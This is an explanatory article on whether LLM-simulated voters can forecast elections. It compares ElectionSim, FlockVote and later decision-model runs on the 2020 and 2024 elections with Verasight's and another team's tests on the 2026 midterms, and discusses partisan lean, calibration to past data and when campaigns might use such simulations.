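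The 331,836 agents are about as many as in ElectionSim's largest run, so sample size does not explain the lower error. The agents now had 12 personal attributes instead of five, and the LLM could reason before answering. Either change could have helped, but the team did not test them separately. They did test adding the posts, which lowered GPT-4o-mini's battleground error from 5.2 to 3.9 points, whereas in ElectionSim it had raised the error slightly. This makes the team's earlier explanation, knowledge leakage, look even weaker.

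### The 2024 election, run again in 2026

In October 2026, Duan, Lin and colleagues returned to the 2024 election in *General Decision Models*, whose corresponding author, Zhongyu Wei, also led ElectionSim. They used a new kind of model, called a decision model, which chooses among fixed options and gives each one a probability without writing any text. Their model, SII-Decision-27B, is built from the LLM Qwen3.8-27B. It uses the probabilities that the LLM assigns to the option labels as the first word of its answer. The team trained it to give immediately the probabilities that the LLM would otherwise reach after reasoning.

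ElectionSim sampled about 330,000 voters, one for every 1,000 inhabitants, and described each by state, five demographic attributes and recent posts. An earlier checkpoint of the model then estimated each voter's probability of choosing Harris, once with her name first and once with Trump's first. Her predicted share in each state is the average of these probabilities over its voters. Each voter needs only two quick passes through the model, so the method takes much less computation than having an LLM write hundreds of thousands of answers.

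Duan and colleagues compared the results with archived output from the original pipeline, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote each vote.

| Method | Election | Correct, of 51 | Correct, of 15 battlegrounds | Could the model have known the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of November 2024 | 2024 | – | 12 | no |
| Archived GPT-4o-mini output | 2024 | 46 | 11 | no |
| SII-Decision-27B | 2024 | 47 | 12 | yes |
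| Repeating the 2020 winners | 2024 | 45 | 9 | – |
| SocioVerse with DeepSeek-V3 | almost certainly 2020 | 47 | 13 | yes |

Only the first row is clearly a forecast. The group's SocioVerse paper names a July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, which could not have learned the result. But if the researchers produced the archived output after the election, they knew the result when they chose the settings. The output also gets one fewer battleground right than the shares published in November 2024, so it may come from a different run. Qwen3.8-27B dates from 2026, and its training text very probably covers the 2024 election.

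Even with that advantage, SII-Decision-27B got only two more contests right than repeating the 2020 winners would have. It picked the wrong winner in four states, three of them battlegrounds, and Trump won all four. The fourth state must also have voted for Trump in 2020, because no state outside the 15 battlegrounds changed sides, so repeating the 2020 result would have got it right. The model's vote-share errors were about twice as large as those of the archived output.

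Duan and colleagues attribute the large errors to a model's ability to pick the likeliest option while misjudging its probability. They gave Jev, a commercial decision model, 100 problems with four possible outcomes whose true probabilities could be calculated from the prompt. Jev picked the likeliest outcome every time, but gave it an average probability of 89 percent when the correct average was 36 percent. If a model overestimates probabilities in this way for voters, averaging them produces the kind of exaggeration described above.

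This may not be what happened in the election run, which used a different model. On the team's general benchmark, SII-Decision-27B's confidence in its chosen answers matched its accuracy more closely than any other tested model's did. The largest errors were in thinly sampled states such as Wyoming and Alaska, which suggests a problem with the inputs. At one voter per 1,000 inhabitants, Wyoming still has nearly 600 agents, enough to keep random error to about 4 points, but ANES would have only about 14 respondents there if it sampled in proportion to population.

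### The Democratic lean

Duan and colleagues found that every 2024 run they examined overstated Harris's share, by two to six points on average. These were the SII-Decision-27B run, the archived GPT-4o-mini output and two preliminary runs with Jev. In the 2020 simulations, a bias towards Democrats would have looked the same as a memory of Biden's victory. For 2024, a model that remembered the result would add votes for Trump, so memory cannot explain the lean towards Harris.

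Old inputs might explain part of it, since a simulation that matches each state to its 2020 party totals starts from a better year for the Democrats. The model may also contribute. In one of the Jev runs, which used demographic profiles without posts, liberal Republicans defected to Harris about twice as often as conservative Democrats defected to Trump. This would be a bias only if real voters in these two groups defect at more similar rates. The run's errors were again all in states that Trump won, and each state had thousands of simulated voters, so sampling chance is an unlikely cause.

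The lean is much less consistent in the November 2024 forecast. The forecast overstated Harris's share by an average of 1.5 points across the 15 battlegrounds, but understated it in eight of them. The average is positive only because of New Hampshire, Nevada and Virginia. Subtracting 1.5 points from her share in every state would lower the error only from 6.7 to 6.5 points, and the forecast would still have the wrong winner in Michigan, Nevada and Pennsylvania.

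## Can simulated voters predict an election before it happens?

Two teams used simulated voters to predict the US midterm elections of November 2026 before the results were known. One simulation did somewhat worse than polling averages from the same day. The other was off by about as much as the polls, but in the opposite direction. Most earlier evidence, including ElectionSim's 2020 score, comes from elections whose results the researchers already knew or could have been in the LLM's training data.

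### The case for simulated polls

*Using AI for Political Polling* says supporters hope LLMs can answer questions that nobody has asked before, produce more data on groups too small for a survey to measure, and explain their answers when questioned further. Polling an LLM is also cheap. Even *AI polls are fake polls*, a critical article, acknowledges that some techniques reproduce the headline results of surveys quickly and at low cost.

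Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) provided the first strong evidence for this idea in *Out of One, Many*. They turned facts about ANES respondents, such as race, gender, age, ideology and party, into short first-person backstories and asked GPT-3, an early LLM, how each person had voted for president. GPT-3's answers matched the respondents' answers in 90 percent of cases across the surveys of 2012 to 2020, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026). GPT-3's training text predates the 2020 election, so the model could not have learned that result in training. But the backstories included party, which probably accounts for much of the match.

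Predicting most individual votes correctly also doesn't guarantee accurate totals. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) used two LLMs to predict the votes of ANES respondents in 2012, 2016 and 2020. About 85 percent of the predictions were right, yet the vote shares for some demographic groups were off by 10 points or more. Wrong predictions cancel out only if they favor both sides equally, and within a group they often didn't. This weakens the claim that simulated voters can provide detail on small groups. Asking the LLM repeatedly and taking the majority answer did not help, because it made the same mistakes each time, and instructing it to be fair could double a group's error.

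### Two more simulations of presidential elections

Chenxiao Yu and co-authors simulated the 2020 and 2024 elections in *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science* (2024). Their method splits the prediction into steps that add a voter's demographics, ideology and the politics of the time. An early version is dated 22 October 2024, two weeks before the vote. The December version compares the simulation with the 2024 result, so the team knew the outcome when they finished it. Qi and colleagues report that the simulated voters overstated differences by gender, ethnicity, age and education, even where the overall totals improved.

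*FlockVote* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulated the 2024 election in the seven swing states, with 1,000 agents in each. Unlike ElectionSim's agents, these have no party or ideology in their profiles, which list state, race, sex, age, occupation, industry, education and religion, drawn from census and church statistics. The prompt summarizes the candidates' positions on the economy, immigration and abortion. Each agent then gives its probabilities of voting for Trump, voting for Harris and doing neither.

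The simulation gave Trump six of the seven states, all but Nevada. In the election, he won all seven. The LLM, a version of Qwen-Max, dates from April 2024, so its training data could not have included the result. It is unclear whether the researchers knew the result when they ran the simulation, since they published the paper in December 2025. They call their choice of LLM "fortuitous" and critical to their success. Figures in the paper's appendix support this, and the table below converts those for Pennsylvania into Harris's share of the two-party vote.

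| LLM | States won by Trump, of 7 | Harris in Pennsylvania, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max, September 2024 | 2 | 50.7 |
| Qwen-Max, April 2024 (main model) | 6 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 47.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 7 | 35.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 7 | 34.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 7 | 28.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7 | 18.7 |
| Actual result | 7 | 49.1 |

Six LLMs predicted the right winner everywhere, but all six underestimated Harris by at least 14 points in Pennsylvania. According to the paper's text, every tested model predicted a Republican victory there, but the September version of Qwen-Max did not.

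The main model's shares imply an RMSE of 1.9 points across the seven states, much better than the 6.5 for ElectionSim's forecast. But this model, the best of nine LLMs, did no better than repeating the 2020 shares, which would also have given an RMSE of 1.9.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how stable the agents' answers are. Across eight wordings of the candidates' positions, Democratic support in Pennsylvania ranged from 36.2 to 58.6 percent. They describe the wording changes as trivial, but at least one removed background such as a sentence on high inflation, so the agents may have been reacting partly to content. Changing the order of the candidates is a cleaner test because it leaves the content the same. One agent, an elderly woman, gave Harris a probability of 0.5 and Trump 0.3 when the answer form listed Trump first. When it listed Harris first, she gave Harris 0.3 and Trump 0.5.

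### Too little variety, and the wrong differences

Simulated voters with the same profile disagree with each other less than real people do. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT the profiles of ANES respondents. Its average answers resembled the real averages but varied far less, and the same prompt gave different results over three months, as Verasight recounts. Nearly half of the links between people's traits and their opinions differed significantly from those in the human data, and about a third of those ran in the opposite direction, according to *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026). A campaign could therefore get the average right and still be wrong about who holds which view.

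Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, offer an explanation for the missing variety. Suppose a share p of a group holds one of two opinions, and the LLM gives that opinion with probability q. Its chance of matching a randomly chosen member is:

```
chance of a match = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)
```

Whenever p is above one half, the chance of a match is highest at q = 1, which means always giving the majority opinion. In a group that splits 55 to 45, answering in proportion matches 50.5 percent of the time, while always giving the majority opinion matches 55 percent. An LLM rewarded for matches would therefore learn never to give the minority opinion. The proof depends on that reward, but in its basic training an LLM does best by giving each possible next word its true probability, so the argument applies better to the later tuning of chatbots.

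Asking for probabilities instead of a single choice, as FlockVote does, keeps minority opinions in the total if the probabilities are right.

The errors between groups are harder to correct because they don't follow a consistent pattern. Boelaert and colleagues (2025) tested and rejected the idea that an LLM's answers simply reflect the views of the people who write most of its training text, which researchers could identify and adjust for. Li, Li and Qiu summarize Boelaert and colleagues' finding as a "machine bias", in which errors are unpredictable and subpopulations differ much less than they do among real people.

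Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026), in the Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, report that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the gaps between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. Yu's simulation also exaggerated the gaps, but Verasight found them too small in 2026. The way researchers collect answers may explain some of this difference. Making a model choose one answer can exaggerate a group's slight tendency, while asking it for probabilities can hide a real divide if its estimates are cautious. None of these studies isolates that effect, so a user cannot know in advance which way to correct a new sample.

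Results also depend on the country. Qi and colleagues report that when Von der Heyde and colleagues simulated voters in the 2024 European Parliament elections, accuracy varied considerably between countries and languages. Neruda and colleagues did reproduce the Czech Republic's 2021 parliamentary result with a low average error, by describing 3,880 survey respondents to four OpenAI models in Czech without naming a party. But all four models' training data extended past that election, and the paper presents its contribution as methodological rather than predictive. The team also asked the models directly for the election result to see what they already knew, a check that ElectionSim lacks.

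The method has had particular trouble with new questions, which are supposed to be one of its strengths. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, an earlier Verasight report by Morris, Leff and Enns, compared simulated answers with real polls. The simulated answers came within 2.1 points of the polls on approval of Trump and 1.8 points on the House vote, two questions that pollsters ask constantly. On newer or less prominent questions, they were off by up to 12.8 points. A gap like this would be expected if the LLM relies partly on polls in its training data. Answers to hypothetical questions are even harder to assess, because there is often no real answer to compare them with.

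### Two tests on the 2026 midterms

Morris, Leff and Enns then set up an out-of-sample test by forecasting 14 competitive Senate races and freezing the forecasts five weeks before the vote. Verasight started from a table of 21 million cells, each representing a type of voter, and adjusted it to fit the 2024 election result and the Pew Research Center's 2026 figures on party identification. The team drew 1,000 profiles per state from this table. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then gave the probability that each simulated person would vote for each side.

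The other test concerned the national vote for the House of Representatives. Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, drew on psychological research into how people answer surveys. Their simulated voters have biographies and memories of important events, and some also receive news. Each works through a series of steps before answering whether it would vote and for whom. The team ran a single weekly wave and converted the answers into national and district estimates with multilevel regression and post-stratification. This method estimates the opinion of each type of voter, drawing partly on answers from similar types, and then weights the types by how common they are in each place.

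The table shows errors in the margin between the parties, in percentage points, which are twice as large as errors in the two-party share.

| Measure | Simulated voters | Polling average |
|---|---|---|
| Senate: RMSE | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Senate: average lean | 5.7 too Republican | 3.8 too Republican |
| Senate: winners called, of 14 | 9 | 10 |
| House: Democratic lead | 18.7 | 8.7 |
| House: error, if the real lead is 14 | 4.7 too Democratic | 5.3 too Republican |

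In the Senate test, the polls did slightly better on every measure. About two thirds of the gap in squared error comes from the simulation's stronger Republican lean. Without either lean, the RMSE would be about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. Fourteen races in one election are also a small sample, since a single national swing affects them all.

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome of this comparison. It also scored the forecasts against preliminary returns from 5 November, two days after the vote. Both methods are measured against the same result, so later counts are unlikely to change the comparison much. The 6.4-point error that the company reports for polls is also large, and some pollsters did far better close to the vote. Stevenson (2026) calculated in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* that the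 average error of the final polls in the six toss-up Senate races ranged from 2.1 points for *The New York Times*/Siena to 7.15 for Emerson.

The House estimate was slightly closer to the result than the polling average was. On 13 November, Morris (2026) projected a Democratic lead of about 14 points in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*. One national number is weak evidence about a method, and a difference of 0.6 points is smaller than the uncertainty in "about 14". Jonaitis and colleagues list leftward bias among the problems they still have to solve. The added biographies, memories and news moved the estimate towards the Democrats, the direction the polls suggested, but it overshot both the polls and the result.

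### Did the 2024 calibration cause the Republican lean?

Verasight's simulation leaned towards the Republicans, while most runs of ElectionSim and its successors on the 2024 election leaned towards the Democrats. Old data could explain both leanings, because ElectionSim's party totals came from 2020 and Verasight matched its profiles to the result of 2024, a better year for Republicans than 2026.

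The figures in Morris allow a rough estimate of the effect. Trump won the two-party vote by 1.5 points in 2024, but 2026 voters had preferred Harris by about 5. Harris voters backed Democratic House candidates by 97 to 2 percent, and Trump voters backed Republicans by 91 to 7. If the two groups had voted the same way but made up the same shares of the electorate as in 2024, the Democratic lead would have been about 6 points smaller, which is close to Verasight's lean of 5.7 points.

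The match is close but not conclusive. The estimate uses national House figures, while the test covered 14 Senate races. Verasight also updated its party figures to 2026, which should have removed some of the lean. Still, the largest errors were among young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, and this last group backed the Democrats 71 to 25 percent. A simulation anchored to the previous election has little information about people who didn't vote in it.

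Pollsters had the same difficulty. Morris attributes most of their error to turnout models, and finds that those relying most on past voting seem to have done worst. A Republican lean in 2026 is therefore not evidence that the LLM favored Republicans. The LLM may even have favored Democrats and the calibration hidden it.

### Why simulations still need surveys

An LLM can guess how a 30-year-old independent in Ohio would vote, but it can't count how many such people there are, or how many became independents last year. Every system here takes those numbers from data on real people. ElectionSim uses ANES and a Census Bureau survey, Verasight uses Pew's party figures, and the Czech simulation copies each voter from a survey respondent. FlockVote avoids party totals but relies on the American Community Survey, and its three campaign issues come from voter surveys by Pew, Gallup and NBC. ElectionSim's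 results were poor with random sampling, which shows how much depends on such totals.

Researchers also need surveys to check the results. Election results show the total vote in each state but not how young people or independents voted, so Verasight had to compare its results for such groups with a large survey of voters. Simulation can save money on additional questions, but if it replaced surveys, its inputs would go out of date.

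### Should campaigns rely on it?

Political parties may want simulated voters more to test messages than to forecast elections. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) consider when a party may use them in place of a focus group, a small moderated discussion among voters. Their answer depends first on what the party wants to learn. If it wants to know how people form opinions by talking to each other, they always recommend human groups. LLM agents tend to agree too readily, drift out of their roles and suppress minority views, which distorts the discussion the party wants to observe.

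Their rule for comparing messages depends on how serious a mistake would be. A party may use simple prompted characters to generate internal ideas. For real but reversible decisions, it should use agents grounded in population data, as ElectionSim's are, or add a quick check with real people. Before paying for advertisements or targeting voters, it must test with humans, and may use a simulation only to suggest what to test next.

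Comparing messages avoids one problem with forecasting, because a constant lean towards one party cancels out when the same agents judge two slogans. But in FlockVote, the order of two names on an answer form could reverse an agent's preference, so a difference in how agents judge two slogans may have nothing to do with the slogans' content.

Novelli and colleagues also warn of "results shopping", in which a faction repeats a simulation until it gets the answer it wants. Parties already use focus groups selectively, but a simulation costs far less to repeat, and changing the LLM moved Harris's share in Pennsylvania from 19 to 51 percent. Party staff could also lose the skill of interpreting real conversations. Novelli and colleagues argue that telling polite agreement from conviction takes constant practice, and that a party cannot regain the skill in the middle of an electoral crisis.

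The broader objection is that simulated opinion could replace voters' own. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), which develops a method for such simulations, warns that people could use them to test manipulative messages at scale or "present synthetic opinion as real". It advises against replacing surveys with simulations, especially for groups that are scarce in the training data. A party can learn from a poll that its supporters have changed their minds, but a simulated supporter changes only when someone changes the model, the profile or the prompt. In Verasight's test, the simulation was least accurate for people without firm party ties, whose views a campaign has the most reason to ask about.
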